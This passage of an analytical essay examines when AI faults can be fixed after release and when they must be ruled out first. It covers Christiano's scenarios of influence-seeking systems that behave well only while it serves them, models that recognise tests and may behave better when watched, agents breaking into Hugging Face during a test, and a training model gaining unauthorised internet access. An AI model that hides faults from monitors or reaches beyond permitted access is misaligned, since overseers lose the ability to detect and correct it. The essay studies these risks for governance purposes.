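Both versions assume a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes, and an agent that knows its environment well. The same paper proves that with a less capable agent, even a proxy containing very little information can produce better results than an uninformed policy if developers limit how hard the agent optimises it. They can do this by keeping a model close to its original behaviour or by stopping training early. This is a reason to rely on correction with limited systems, and a reason not to rely on it once a system is capable enough to cause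 a disaster the first time it goes wrong.

### When correction itself becomes a proxy

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) expects correction to work for a while and then gradually fail. He argues that machine learning makes it easier to pursue goals that people can measure quickly, such as persuading someone, but does less for goals such as helping them work out what is true. People will notice the resulting problems and improve the proxies. But as the systems become more complex, people will need automated help to improve them, and they will judge that help by another easily measured proxy. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

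He also describes a more sudden failure, in which training produces systems that seek influence and behave well only while doing so serves them. He warns that if developers fix every small failure promptly, society may get no warning from medium-sized failures before one it can't recover from.

Christiano's essay describes a possible future and offers no experiment or proof. It assumes that people will use AI very widely and that human reasoning won't keep up, and Christiano admits that any precise account of a catastrophe is unlikely to come true. Something like his first concern has already happened at Facebook, which judged a proposed fix by its effect on the metric the fix was supposed to correct. Keeping some user surveys out of the ranking could delay the problem.

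Publishing what went wrong partly answers his point about warnings. OpenAI fixed the GPT-4o update within days, but other developers can still learn from its account of the mistake.

Competition could weaken correction even if the technical problems are manageable. The blogger thezvi argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that companies will remove people from the process once they no longer contribute to it, and will give AI more authority because this works better locally. The people removed would include some who might notice a flawed proxy.

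### Systems that recognise tests

The cost-prediction software ranked a patient the same way whether or not anyone was auditing it, but newer AI models may behave differently when they recognise a test. GPT-5.2 could identify nearly all of OpenAI's conventional tests as tests. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI now recommends that developers track whether models recognise tests and set limits beyond which they block a model.

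If a model behaves better when it detects a test, checks before release will miss some of its faults, so monitoring real use becomes more important. But a model that also detects this monitoring might behave better then too, which would hide its faults. None of the systems in the record is known to have done this, so we can't estimate from their detection lags how long such a fault would stay hidden.

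Some harm also happens before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. On 20 September, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a research model in training used a faulty network setting to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The company has since built a control system that can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order, but somebody still has to notice the problem and give the order.

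### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to monitor them after release and report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them. High-risk systems include many that public agencies use to decide on benefits, so the requirements would probably cover a model like Rotterdam's. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to track and report serious incidents since August 2025.

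Reporting deadlines don't shorten the time it takes to notice a fault, because they start only when the provider learns of it. They also suit sudden events better than flawed proxies. A young patient's longer wait for a liver, for example, might never look like an incident. The duty to monitor could help more, provided the operator monitors the true objective as well as the proxy.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company applies Europe's AI Act and California's law on frontier AI. It mainly covers models OpenAI has released externally, but also some internal uses where a model might get around human oversight.

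### What OpenAI has committed to

OpenAI already treats some risks as unsuitable for correction after release. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) prioritizes risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Systems that reach its "High" capability level need adequate safeguards before release, and those that reach "Critical" also need them during development. The framework tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. It doesn't track sycophancy, and OpenAI started rolling out the sycophantic version of GPT-4o nine days after publishing the framework.

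In September 2026 OpenAI went further, stating in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, this would be a *safety case*, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, but OpenAI calls them an aspiration for AI and doubts that AI safety cases can yet be as rigorous.

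The guidelines include several measures that would help with the weak points in the record. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another team member has to look for holes in the safety case and write a dissenting report, and each senior reviewer can veto the training run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. After a serious incident, researchers look for the root cause and the company publishes the findings. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, adds that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, which would make it easier to stop a fault from spreading the way the goblins did.

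However, a safety case depends on the quality of its evidence. One for the GPT-4o update could have cited good offline evaluations and a successful A/B test, both of which would have been misleading. A dissenting report might have helped by making the testers' doubts a formal part of the decision. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and exclude internal and external deployment, according to The Indian Express. By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and was holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra until the model could meet the company's safety standards.

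OpenAI is also letting more outsiders look for faults. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will get access to some of OpenAI's internal models, training data and monitoring systems. METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. The access gives outsiders the kind of evidence that Twitter's auditors had to collect with a browser extension. OpenAI acknowledges that the work also supports commitments it made to the White House. In the same week, California sued the company, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

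Most of these measures are still promises by one company. Writing for OpenAI in September 2026, Lehane said the company wanted Congress to pass mandatory safety rules based on what a system can do (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published that November, argues for limits on how capable superintelligent AI becomes relative to people. That argument fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result, in which correction works only while people can keep up with the system.

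### Choosing an approach

Faults in the same system can call for different approaches. OpenAI could reasonably count on users to report an irritating tone, but not on people in a mental health crisis to report that a chatbot was making the crisis worse. An operator can apply the table below to each fault it can foresee and use the most cautious row that fits.

| Approach | When it fits | What to have ready before release | Examples |
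|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on correction after release | People can recognise the fault in their own results within days, the harm is repairable, and a fix costs the operator little | An earlier version or another fallback, and someone with the authority to switch to it | An irritating tone in a chatbot; misleading video titles |
| Release with added measurement | The fault shows only across many people, grows slowly, or would be expensive for the operator to fix, but the harm is bearable | A measure of the true objective that stays out of the proxy, a comparison group, access for outsiders, and a level of harm at which the operator must act | Facebook's ranking; Rotterdam's fraud model |
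| Rule out the gap first | One failure could do severe harm that nobody can repair, the harm could begin during testing, or the system might hide the fault | Evidence that an independent reviewer has tried to refute, and the power to stop the release or the training run | The five-year cap in the liver score; AI agents able to break into other companies' systems |
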